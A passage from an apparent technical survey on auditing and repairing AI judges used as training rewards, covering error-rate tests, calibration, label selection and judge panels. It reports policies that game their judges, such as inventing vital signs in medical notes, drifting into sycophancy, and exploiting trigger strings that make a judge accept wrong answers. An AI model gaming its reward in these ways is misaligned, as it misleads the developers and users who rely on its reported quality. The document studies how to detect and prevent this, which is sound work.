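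Small changes in a judge's error rates still matter when two policies are close in quality. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the judge's TPR is 0.90 on the old system and 0.87 on the new one, with an FPR of 0.05 on both. A true gain from 63% to 65% then appears as a loss of 0.25 points, and adding more tasks makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. To detect the three-point drop in TPR, a developer would need about 1,770 correct responses from each system, which means labeling about 2,700 responses per system. By the same formula, detecting the two-point gain from true labels alone would take about 9,000 labels per system.

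A test that finds no difference may have too few responses to detect one. If the judge had accepted 20 of 100 wrong responses from each policy, the interval for the change would run from −0.11 to 0.11. Because validation samples are usually small, Goldstein and colleagues argue that the most defensible default is to assume differential error within the range the data allow.

The developer can instead set the largest tolerable change in advance, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. A rise in FPR inflates reported accuracy by the rise times the share of wrong responses, so at 80% accuracy a ten-point rise adds two points. If the FPR hasn't changed from 0.20, about 250 wrong responses per set give an 80% chance that the interval's upper end stays below ten points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which looks for changes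 in models' behavior rather than judges' errors, also sets such limits in advance. It runs its test on two samples from the same model as well, where any difference it finds is a false alarm. The developer could check for false alarms in the same way by comparing two batches of base outputs.

### Several responses to the same prompt

These sample sizes assume that the responses are independent. Responses to one prompt usually aren't, because a judge that misses a mistake in one answer will often miss the same mistake in another. Suppose the 100 wrong responses in each set are five answers to each of 20 prompts, and the judge's verdicts on wrong answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what the simple formula gives. The interval for the 15-point rise widens to between −0.06 and 0.36, so the test no longer rules out an unchanged error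 rate.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one reading test, but only 1.1 times as large on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, draws prompts at random with replacement and keeps all the responses to each one together. For the before-and-after test, each draw should include both policies' responses to the prompt, which preserves the benefit of using the same prompts for both. By Miller's formula, comparing two models question by question halves the variance of the difference if their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.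 The gain is smaller for an FPR because only prompts that both policies got wrong form pairs.

A developer with a fixed labeling budget should spend it on more prompts rather than more answers per prompt. In one of Miller's examples, sampling a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Doubling the number of questions, with one answer each, requires the same number of labels and cuts the variance by half.

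### Checking more than once during training

Developers may want to repeat the test at several checkpoints so they can stop a run before it does much damage. Each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulated four audits, each at the 5% level, in which nothing was wrong. At least one audit raised an alarm in 16.5% to 19.5% of cases. Dividing the 5% among the audits (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to 6.5% or less.

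Testing both of the judge's error rates at four checkpoints makes eight comparisons, and correcting for multiple comparisons requires more labeled responses. To detect a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 in the judge's error rate on wrong responses, each set needs about 470 wrong responses instead of 290.

If the developer wants to check for a change after every new label, a running bet works better. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and, for each wrong response from the current policy, multiplies the stake by 1.4 if the judge accepted the response and by 0.9 if the judge rejected it. While the FPR is still 0.20, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. By a theorem Ville published in 1939, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. If the FPR has risen to 0.5, the stake will typically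 reach 20 after about 26 wrong responses. The multipliers assume that the base FPR is known, so a cautious developer would compute them from the upper end of the confidence interval for that rate.

*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) uses bets of this kind to watch for changes in the judge itself. On the same data, an ordinary significance test repeated after each observation raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

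### New answers or a new mix of prompts

Even when both policies get the same prompts, their wrong responses can come from different prompts. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, this difference alone raised the pooled FPR from 0.20 to 0.27.

To separate the two effects, the developer calculates the trained policy's FPR within each difficulty level, then averages these rates, weighted by the base policy's mix of failures. Suppose the FPR in that example had also risen from 0.10 to 0.15 on easy tasks and from 0.30 to 0.40 on hard ones. The trained policy's 50 easy and 250 hard failures give a pooled FPR of 0.36. The base policy's even mix would give 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.275. Of the 16-point rise from the base policy's 0.20, 7.5 points come from the new answers and the rest from the change in the mix of failures.

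Wang's stricter check uses only problems that both policies had always failed. This keeps the mix of problems almost fixed but covers only the hardest ones. Grouping problems by difficulty also misses some variation, because the mix can change within a level.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, describe a related false alarm. It affects judges that check one requirement among several, such as whether an answer has the right format. A developer might measure such a judge by how well it separates fully successful answers from all the others. Even a perfect format checker then has an AUC of only

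1 − q/2,

where q is the share of unsuccessful answers whose format is right. As the policy learns the format, q approaches 1 and the AUC falls towards 0.5, which is chance. In their experiment on GSM8K, the share of successful answers rose from 30% to 65%, while the format judge's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The judge could still separate successful answers from badly formatted ones almost perfectly, but hardly any badly formatted ones remained. The developer should test each such judge on the failures it is meant to catch, which may mean keeping some base outputs in the test set.

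### Testing the corrected score

A developer who only wants to report a policy's accuracy can test the corrected score directly. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan use labeled base outputs to fit a curve that predicts the true label from the judge's score and, optionally, the response length. This prediction is the corrected score. They then label a small sample of responses from each new policy (they recommend 50 to 200) and subtract the prediction from the true label to get each response's residual. The corrected score is unbiased for a policy exactly when the policy's mean residual is zero.

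They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. Scores from GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1, served as the true labels. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B, and there were four others to test:

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Same model with a different random seed | Passed |
| Same model with a different system prompt | Passed |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | Passed |
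| Deliberately unhelpful responses | Failed, mean residual −0.31 |

The corrected score therefore overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan say the ranking was still right because this policy's corrected value, about 0.48, was well below the others' values of about 0.75. That holds only if 0.48 is the value before subtracting 0.31. If it is the value after the subtraction, the earlier value was about 0.79, which would have ranked the worst policy first.

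None of these policies had trained against the judge, and deliberately confusing responses are much easier to detect than fluent errors. In a separate test on Python problems, GPT-4o mini also overrated its own programs by an average of 0.065 relative to unit tests.

The test also works on accept-or-reject verdicts. In the original table, 450 of the 550 accepted responses and 50 of the 450 rejected ones were correct, so the predicted probability of being correct is 0.82 for an accepted response and 0.11 for a rejected one. In the earlier worked failure, where the FPR rose to 0.60 and the policy's accuracy stayed at 0.50, the average prediction is 0.66, which gives a mean residual of −0.16. With 100 labels, the test would detect this bias about 93% of the time. For a bias of five points, the chance of detection is roughly even with 200 labels.

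A nonzero residual doesn't prove that the judge's error rates changed. If accuracy rises to 0.60 while the error rates stay at 0.9 and 0.2, the average prediction is 0.55 and the mean residual is +0.05. Landesberg and Narayan found the same weakness with real preference data. About 51% of the labels in the data they were evaluating were positive. When they changed that share to 30% or 70% in the labeled set, their estimate was off by 14 points, while the bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed under one point.

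A zero residual doesn't prove that the error rates held, either. Suppose the policy's accuracy rises to 0.60 and the judge's FPR rises from 0.20 to 0.38, while its TPR stays at 0.9. The judge then accepts 69% of the responses, and the average prediction is correct at 0.60. The curve's underestimate of the accuracy gain has cancelled the overestimate caused by the extra false acceptances. Although the reported accuracy is right, the judge now accepts almost twice the share of wrong answers, and further training against it could make the problem worse.

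Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the mean residual separately in ten bands of predicted score, which can reveal errors that cancel out in the overall mean. A judge with only two verdicts has only two bands, and in this example the mean residual is −0.04 among accepted responses and +0.08 among rejected ones. Comparing the two policies' FPRs detects the problem more directly and requires about 100 wrong responses from each.

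### Labeling only what the judge accepted

A developer worried about false acceptances might spend the whole labeling budget on accepted responses. Those labels can't give an FPR, because the sample contains no wrong responses that the judge rejected. They give the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which can fall while the FPR rises. For example, if the policy's accuracy rises to 0.80 and the FPR doubles to 0.40, this share falls from 18% in the original table to 10%.

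Labeling a sample of the rejected responses helps only if the developer accounts for the small fraction labeled. Suppose the developer labels all 550 accepted responses in the original table and a random 45 of the 450 rejected ones, of which 5 turn out to be correct and 40 wrong. Without this adjustment, the labels give a TPR of 450/455 = 0.99 and an FPR of 100/140 = 0.71, but the true rates are 0.90 and 0.20.

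Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually offer a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so they know little about how many cancers the test misses. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern as in the example, with sensitivity overestimated and specificity underestimated. It also warns against using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones, which makes both rates look better than they are. A developer would make that mistake by sending accepted responses to experts and rejected ones to a quick script.

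The standard correction, due to Begg and Greenes, counts each labeled rejection ten times here, because the developer labeled one in ten. This recovers 450/500 and 100/500. But the TPR estimate now depends on the five correct responses among the labeled rejections. If the sample had contained two instead, the estimate would have been 0.96. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found in simulations that such corrections fail when there are few false negatives.

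### Errors in the true labels

Training can change the format of a policy's answers, and the program that extracts them may then mark correct answers wrong. A good judge will accept most of those, and each one counts as a false positive. If a share m of the "wrong" responses are really correct, the measured rate is

(1 − m) × FPR + m × TPR.

With an FPR of 0.20, a TPR of 0.90 and m = 0.1, the measured FPR is 0.27, even though the judge hasn't changed.

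Wang first graded responses with a program that required a marker before the final answer. Some policies stopped writing the marker, so two runs with the 7B judge were scored at 1% and 6% accuracy by the end, although their real accuracy hadn't fallen. Wang then switched to a more lenient program. In all 17 of the mistakes Wang found in its grading, the response gave the right answer in a sentence and another number followed it, as in "240 oysters in 2 hours". Before trusting a rise in FPR, a developer should read some responses from both policies that the judge accepted but the program marked wrong.

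Using a second AI judge as the reference can completely hide a rise in the first judge's FPR. Suppose the trained policy writes 100 wrong responses and the first judge accepts 60. If the reference judge accepts 50 of those 60, the developer counts them as correct. That leaves 50 responses labeled wrong, of which the first judge accepted 10, so the measured FPR is 0.20 when the real one is 0.60. Something close to this could happen in practice, because many of the errors in Zhou's self-play run also passed judges from other model families.

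### Accuracy that rises without learning

A rise in the accuracy of sampled answers can also falsely reassure a developer, because the policy may only be giving its favored answers more often, as in Wang's runs. With the 3B judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's sampled answers became 23 points more accurate by step 50, while its single most likely answers gained 3.5 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 9.4. This difference is a reason to measure accuracy both ways before concluding that the policy has learned something. It isn't a sign that the policy has exploited its judge, because the same thing happened with the true label as the reward.

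Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to make scores less noisy, because doing so changes the model's behavior and can bias the average. For the error-rate test, the developer should sample both policies with the settings used in training or those users will get.

### A judge that changed without notice

Many judges run on another company's servers, and the company may update the model or its instructions without saying so. If a developer judged the base outputs in March and the trained outputs in June, a difference in error rates could come from a change in the judge.

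Yitao Li has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled responses at regular intervals. Because the responses and labels never change, only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the labels. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under evaluation. Stricter judge instructions were harder to diagnose because the new verdicts also made the system look worse, but the method still identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

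For a single before-and-after test, it is enough to rerun the judge on the labeled base outputs in the same session as the trained policy's outputs. But a fixed set of labeled outputs can't show whether a policy has learned to exploit the judge, because it contains none of the policy's new responses. A frozen judge would give the same scores on that set throughout training even if its false positive rate on the policy's current outputs tripled.

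### Bounds without new labels

If labels from the trained policy aren't available, the developer can still work out which values of the policy's accuracy are possible. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that the judge's verdicts alone allow every value from 0 to 1, because the judge might accept correct and wrong responses equally often, and its acceptance rate would then be the same at any accuracy. The paper also proves that, without outside limits on the judge's error rates, a valid 95% confidence interval for the policy's accuracy has to cover the whole range at least 90% of the time.

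Limits on the error rates narrow the range of possible accuracies. In the worked failure, the judge accepted 0.775 of the trained outputs. Suppose the developer knows the TPR is 0.95 and believes the FPR is between 0.2 and 0.7. The accuracy is (0.775 − FPR) / (0.95 − FPR), which is 0.77 at the lower FPR and 0.30 at the higher one. The base policy's accuracy was 0.50, so training may have raised or lowered accuracy substantially.

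Chen, Rambachan and Tamer give a formula for the case where the developer knows only that the TPR is at least s and the FPR is at most f. With an acceptance rate of A, the accuracy lies between

(A − f) / (1 − f) and A / s,

cut off at 0 and 1. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.6, the range is 0.44 to 0.86.

It can be more useful to calculate instead how high the FPR would have to be to overturn a conclusion. With a TPR of 0.95, an acceptance rate of 0.775 means that accuracy has improved on 0.50 only if the FPR is below 0.60. The developer then has to decide whether an FPR below 0.60 is believable, and can't settle this from base outputs. In Wang's runs, FPRs started between 0.16 and 0.56, and 10 of the 12 pairs ended above 0.60.

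Using more AI judges doesn't remove the need for such limits, because the judges may make the same errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses three or more imperfect labelers to estimate quantities that depend on the true labels. The method requires the labelers' errors to be independent given the true label and measured features of the text, such as its difficulty. Zhou's three judges come from different families, but their errors don't look independent given the true label alone. All three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, when independent errors would have produced about 497 such cases. Features of the text might explain the excess, and Egami and Shin can test the assumption with more than three labelers. But whatever makes a wrong answer convincing to every judge may be hard to measure.

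## Repairing the judge or the correction

The right repair depends on how the developer uses the judge's verdicts. If they are used only to report accuracy, new labels for the trained policy's outputs are enough to correct the figure. If they also serve as the reward, correcting the figure doesn't change what the policy has learned, so the developer has to repair the judge or the reward before training again.

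### Re-estimating the error rates

In the worked failure, labels on the trained policy's outputs would show a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.60. With the acceptance rate of 0.775, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give (0.775 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.50, which is the true accuracy, instead of 0.82. PPI++ gives a more precise estimate from the same labels.

The developer needs new labels for each policy, because the next checkpoint may have different error rates. This repair also leaves the reward unchanged, so if training continued, the judge would still reward 60% of the policy's wrong answers.

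### Calibrating on known features

Sometimes the labels show that the judge's errors follow a feature that a program can detect, such as the confident ending in the earlier audit example. The developer can then replace each verdict with the share of base outputs that were correct, given both the verdict and the feature:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Confident ending | 270 of 320 (0.84) | 30 of 80 (0.38) |
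| No confident ending | 180 of 230 (0.78) | 20 of 370 (0.05) |

Calibration that accounts for a feature of the responses works if training changes only how often that feature appears. Suppose the share of responses with a confident ending rises from 40% to 80%, while responses with and without that ending each remain as accurate as before. True accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the average calibrated score is also 0.67. A calibration that ignored the ending would give 0.62.

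Suppose instead that the policy learns to add the ending whether or not its answer is right, so that accuracy stays at 0.50 in both groups. The average calibrated score is then 0.65, which is a worse estimate than the 0.58 from the calibration that ignores the ending. This happens because confident endings were more common with correct answers in the base outputs and no longer are. Using the calibrated score as a reward would also encourage the policy to add the ending. A wrong response would receive 0.61 on average with the ending and 0.15 without it, a wider gap than the 0.50 and 0.125 it receives from the raw verdicts.

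*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) extends calibration to many features at once, including some that nobody has listed. Its method, CallM, adjusts a judge's stated confidence that the first of two responses is better. The aim is multicalibration, which requires the confidence to be right on average within every group of comparisons and every band of confidence. For example, when the first response is much longer and the judge is about 70% confident in it, people should prefer it about 70% of the time. Formally, for each group g and band I,

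|E[(Y − f) × g × 1(f in I)]| ≤ α × τ, where τ² = E[g × f × (1 − f)].

Here Y is 1 if people preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, f is the adjusted confidence, g is 1 for comparisons in the group and 0 for others, and α sets the tolerance.

To find groups automatically, CallM uses a language model to turn each of the two responses in a comparison into a vector of numbers. It subtracts one vector from the other, compresses the result and appends the judge's original confidence. An algorithm called MCGrad then searches these numbers for regions where the confidence is systematically too high or too low, and corrects it there. The paper proves that this can control the bias on a group if the numbers capture either which comparisons belong to the group or how the judge errs on them. If the developer specifies the group by adding a number that marks its members, the guarantee no longer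 depends on the vectors.

On five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons, CallM reduced the judge's worst calibration error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for favoring its own model family. The best reductions from other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Naming the groups cut the remaining length error by about a third. Even when the groups were not named, the judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

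The main drawback is the need for labels. After calibration, the position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset and 13.4% on the smallest, although the datasets also differ in other ways. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* covers only choices between two responses, and nobody trained a policy on the adjusted scores.

CallM's guarantee is also weak for rare groups. For a named group, the largest possible bias in a band is α × τ divided by the share of the data that falls in both the group and the band. Suppose α is 0.01, the judge's confidence is close to 0.5 throughout the group, and one band contains the whole group. The limit is then 1 percentage point if the group makes up a quarter of the data, and 16 points if it makes up one comparison in 1,000. If the base outputs contain no examples of the group, there is no limit, and the trained policy may mostly write responses that belong to that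 group.

### Choosing which outputs to label

The developer can also use labels to repair a judge before the main training run. For instance, the developer might show an editor some outputs that the judge overrated and have the editor rewrite the judge's instructions. The repair can only address errors that appear among the labeled outputs, so the choice of outputs matters. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a way of choosing them called envelope sampling.

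Their argument starts from a bound on regret. Let h be the true reward, r the repaired judge's score, and ρ the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label. Regret is how much worse the policy trained on r is than one trained on h, measured by average true reward minus the KL penalty. They prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage × variance of (h − r) under ρ.

The variance is the recalibration error, which measures how unevenly the repaired judge still errs on outputs like the labeled ones. An error that is the same for every output has no variance and does no harm, because it doesn't change which outputs training favors. Coverage is the largest factor by which training on r, h or a weighted average of the two could make any output more common than it is in ρ.

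Coverage can be very large when the labels come from base outputs. In the earlier example, one wrong answer in 1,000 had a feature that always made the judge accept it, and training at β = 10 raised that share to 89%. Labeling base outputs would give a coverage of about 890 for wrong answers with the feature, so even a small recalibration error would allow a large regret. If half the labeled wrong answers had the feature, their coverage would be about 1.8.

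A developer can't calculate the coverage exactly without knowing h. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that h and r both lie within a set distance of the judge's current scores. For each output, they take the highest probability that any policy trained on a reward within that distance would assign to that output, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. The result is the envelope, and no other choice of ρ has a lower worst-case coverage.

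To sample from this distribution, the developer first trains a temporary policy against the unrepaired judge. The developer then draws outputs from that policy and keeps each with a probability that is higher for outputs the temporary policy rarely writes. This requires an extra training run, and the assumption about distance usually can't be checked.

### Errors that one set of samples misses

In a simplified case from the same paper, a model has one good output and 100 bad ones that the judge overrates, and the bad ones together make up 1% of base outputs. Each label corrects the judge's score only for the labeled output. By the paper's formulas, about 1,540 labels on envelope samples are enough to find all the bad outputs with 95% probability. With 7,100 labels on base outputs, enough bad outputs would probably remain unlabeled that strong training pressure could make over 96% of the trained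 policy's outputs bad.

Labeling the temporary policy's outputs without filtering, though seemingly simpler, mostly reveals whatever the judge overrates most. In a simulation by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the judge gave four rare bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, for instance, training would make the output scored 8 about 400 times as common as an equally rare one scored 5. Labels from the temporary policy would correct the score of 8, but training on the repaired judge would then favor the output scored 5. Regret stayed above 3.4 however many labels they used. An even mixture of base outputs and the temporary policy's outputs had the same problem. With 64 labels on envelope samples, regret fell below 0.2.

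### Invented vital signs

In the more realistic test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote medical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored how complete they were. Because the judge gave credit for documented vital signs, the policy could score higher by inventing them. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other readings, and the judge gave it full marks.

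GPT-5.6 Terra labeled eight notes in place of a physician. A related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the labeled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. The table gives results after 128 training updates, averaged over three seeds.

| Source of the eight notes | Quality, 0 to 1 | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Completeness, original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
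| Base outputs | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Envelope samples | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

The envelope samples prevented the damage but barely improved quality over the untrained model. The base outputs also had some use. In the seed whose new instructions the paper prints, both versions warned against inventing vital signs. The version based on base outputs usually limited a note with invented vital signs to one of the two points for that item, while the version based on envelope samples gave it zero.

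The size of the benefit is uncertain. When Dandapanthula and colleagues repeated the shorter 64-update training twice with the same seed's labeled notes and new instructions, the difference in quality was 0.011 in one run and 0.070 in the other. An earlier version with larger Qwen2.5 models and Claude Opus 4.8 as the reviewer had the same pattern, but it used a single seed. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.8% to 17.4% with base outputs and fell to 0.2% with envelope samples. No physician reviewed the notes in either version.

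### Agreeing with a mistaken user

The other experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user had suggested. A judge instructed to reward agreement scored the choices. Because there were only two possible answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues could use the exponential formula to calculate the effect of training without training the model.

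The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training and would be wrong 37.7% of the time after training against the judge at β = 4. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on base outputs lowered this error rate only to 33.5%. The same number of labels on envelope samples lowered it to 2.1%.

This comparison makes labels on base outputs look less useful than they are. When a reviewer marks one of two answers as correct, the other must be wrong, but the repair changed the judge's score only for the labeled answer. If it had also changed the score for the other answer, labels on base outputs would have fixed nearly every question, even though 97% of those labels were on correct answers.

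### Relabeling in rounds

Many developers already relabel in rounds. They train the policy, label some of its current outputs, update the judge and train again. One such round amounts to labeling the temporary policy's outputs without the envelope's filtering, and on the medical notes it worked about as well. After 64 updates, the numbers of notes with three or more invented vital signs, out of 192, were:

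| Source of labeled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base outputs | 29 | 0.589 | 6.72 |
| Temporary policy | 1 | 0.680 | 3.56 |
| Envelope samples | 4 | 0.666 | 4.62 |

The temporary policy and the envelope shared 17 of their 24 notes, so their similar results aren't surprising. On the trivia questions, 256 labels from the temporary policy left an error of 4.8%, compared with 2.1% for the envelope. The evidence for the envelope's extra filtering therefore comes mostly from the simulation, where the judge overrated bad outputs by very different amounts.

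Repeated rounds could also fix the simulated judge, since each round would expose the next most overrated output. With four such outputs, that might take four batches of labels and four training runs. The envelope is meant to find them all in one batch. Dandapanthula and colleagues didn't run several rounds of either method, so the actual reduction in labeling and training is unknown.

### Having the judge answer first

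Other repairs change how the judge reaches its verdict. Zhou first told a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to recompute the solution itself and to reject when uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers the policy wrote after self-play. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted an acceptance only if the two matched exactly. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

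That test used 128 questions, so an FPR of 0.012 means the judge accepted roughly one wrong answer. In a test with all 1,319 questions, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Its FPR was 0.010 after self-play, and it accepted about 97% of the correct answers. The method also worked with a Llama judge, whose J rose from 0.08 to 0.91 when it had to answer first.

Zhou explains the improvement with an independence bound:

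FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on problems that the policy got wrong.

If the judge accepts only answers that exactly match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only if it got the same wrong answer itself. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its FPR could be at most 0.07. It was lower in practice because two wrong answers to a maths problem usually differ. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the FPR would equal that limit.

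The bound assumes that the policy's answer doesn't influence the judge's own answer. A developer can test this by comparing the judge's false positive rate with its error rate when it solves the problems alone. The judge that Zhou told to recompute had a false positive rate ten times the bound, so seeing the policy's answer must have affected its verdicts.

The method needs tasks with a short final answer that software can compare. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so on coding problems the judge itself has to compare the policy's program with its own solution, and the guarantee no longer applies. Zhou tried this on the best-of-16 coding test described earlier. The gap between acceptance rate and true pass rate fell from 38 to 23 points with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but rose from 59 to 64 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.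 An essay has no single answer to compare, and Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research.

The maths tests were also unusually favorable because the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, with extended reasoning switched off, solved about 20%. A developer with a solver this strong could use its answers as an answer key. If the policy reasons as well as the judge, the problems the policy fails are likely to be hard for the judge too. If the judge solves only half of those, the limit on its FPR is 0.5.

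Zhou rewarded a policy for matching the answers of a judge that solved each problem alone, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds and three seeds. In three runs with a Gemma policy, the FPR was about 0.005. The policies' accuracy hardly changed in either experiment, though, so the runs don't show what would happen if a policy learned to match the judge closely. If the judge always gave the same wrong answer to each of the 7% of problems it can't solve, a policy that learned to match it perfectly would be 93% accurate, and the judge would accept all of its errors, for an FPR of 1. But the judge would overstate the policy's accuracy by only seven points.

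The extra computation is modest if the judge solves the problem without seeing the response, because its solution can be reused to check every response to that problem. If the judge sees the response first, it has to write a new solution for each response.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges could reduce errors if its members made different ones. Zhou tested a panel of Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges that accepted an answer only if all three did. After self-play, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three seeds, and 55% in the most favorable seed. Adding the Qwen and Gemma judges barely helped in that seed, where the Llama judge alone accepted 57%.

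The judges' verdicts on wrong answers had pairwise correlations between 0.29 and 0.38. Judges that never influence each other can still produce such correlations if they all tend to accept the same kinds of answer. Suppose three judges each accept fluent errors with probability 0.8, obvious errors with probability 0.1 and correct answers with probability 0.7. If their decisions are independent within each kind of answer, a panel that requires all three to accept will accept fluent errors with probability 0.51, obvious errors with probability 0.001 and correct answers with probability 0.34. The panel almost eliminates obvious errors, but the expected reward for a fluent error rises from 1.14 times that for a correct answer with one judge to 1.5 times with the panel.

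Majority voting doesn't avoid the problem. Zhou proves that if each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, the same is true of a majority vote, and of any other panel in which an extra vote to accept can't cause a rejection. Making wrong answers look more plausible therefore can't lower the panel's FPR. When Zhou used the strict panel as the training reward, the panel's FPR rose from 0.41 to 0.73 while accuracy stayed the same. The FPR of a larger Qwen judge that wasn't used in training also rose, from 0.56 to 0.85.

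Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much independent information a panel contains. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. As k grows, this approaches 1/φ, so a panel whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 can never be worth more than about 2.6 votes. The table applies the formula to three studies. The last two rows use the correlations that Yang and colleagues measured when they sampled the same judge repeatedly.

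| Study | Votes | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels online shopping data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, one MiniMax judge | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, one Qwen3 judge | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |

Using different model families adds more information than using different prompts. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation averaged 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every individual judge, but Kohli found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three of the language tasks in the main study, scoring 84.2% to the panel's 77.7% on one of them. The effective number of votes describes how much voting reduces noise, which isn't enough to predict whether a panel will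 beat its best judge. A majority vote gives weak judges the same weight as strong ones, so the panel can lose to a member that is much better than the rest.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy Kohli would expect from independent judges. A panel of nine needs about nine times as many judge calls as a single judge, and neither Kohli nor *SynthAVE* trained a policy against such a panel.

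### Training the judge on its mistakes

If labeling turns up a recurring trick, the developer can train the judge to reject it. Gupta and Joshi describe this repair for the judge used in ten maths runs, five of which had collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Researchers searched for short strings that made the judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to reject them. False positives during training, averaged over ten seeds, fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets.

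A new search found other strings that the repaired judge still accepted in 9% to 31% of cases. The experiment involved only one policy and one judge, and its strings were much easier to identify than an ordinary wrong sum in a fluent solution.

### Using true labels for some of the reward

A developer who can't fix the judge can sometimes replace it on a fraction of the training steps. In the arithmetic runs described earlier, Egashira and colleagues avoided a plateau by using a correct checker every tenth step, but needed it every second step to prevent a collapse.

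The difference arises because GRPO compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Once every response triggers a fault like the one for "Certainly", the faulty checker gives them all the same reward, so the policy learns only from the correct checker, and more slowly. A fault like the one for "python" also trains the policy to stop doing the sums. If the policy gets almost everything wrong, the correct checker rejects nearly all its answers, and the policy learns little from those steps either.

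With 256 responses per step, a run of 500 steps needs 12,800 true labels at the lower frequency and 64,000 at the higher one. A program that can check the answers can easily supply that many, but most developers couldn't get them from experts. Egashira and colleagues tested the method only on arithmetic with planted faults. The faulty checker's FPR still rose to 1 in most cases, so even after a successful run a developer couldn't use that checker to report the policy's accuracy.

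Choosing carefully which problems to label may reduce the number of labels needed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of policies trained mainly on self-generated rewards, with true labels for 20% of the problems. Those labels prevented a collapse when the researchers selected the problems, but not when they picked them at random.
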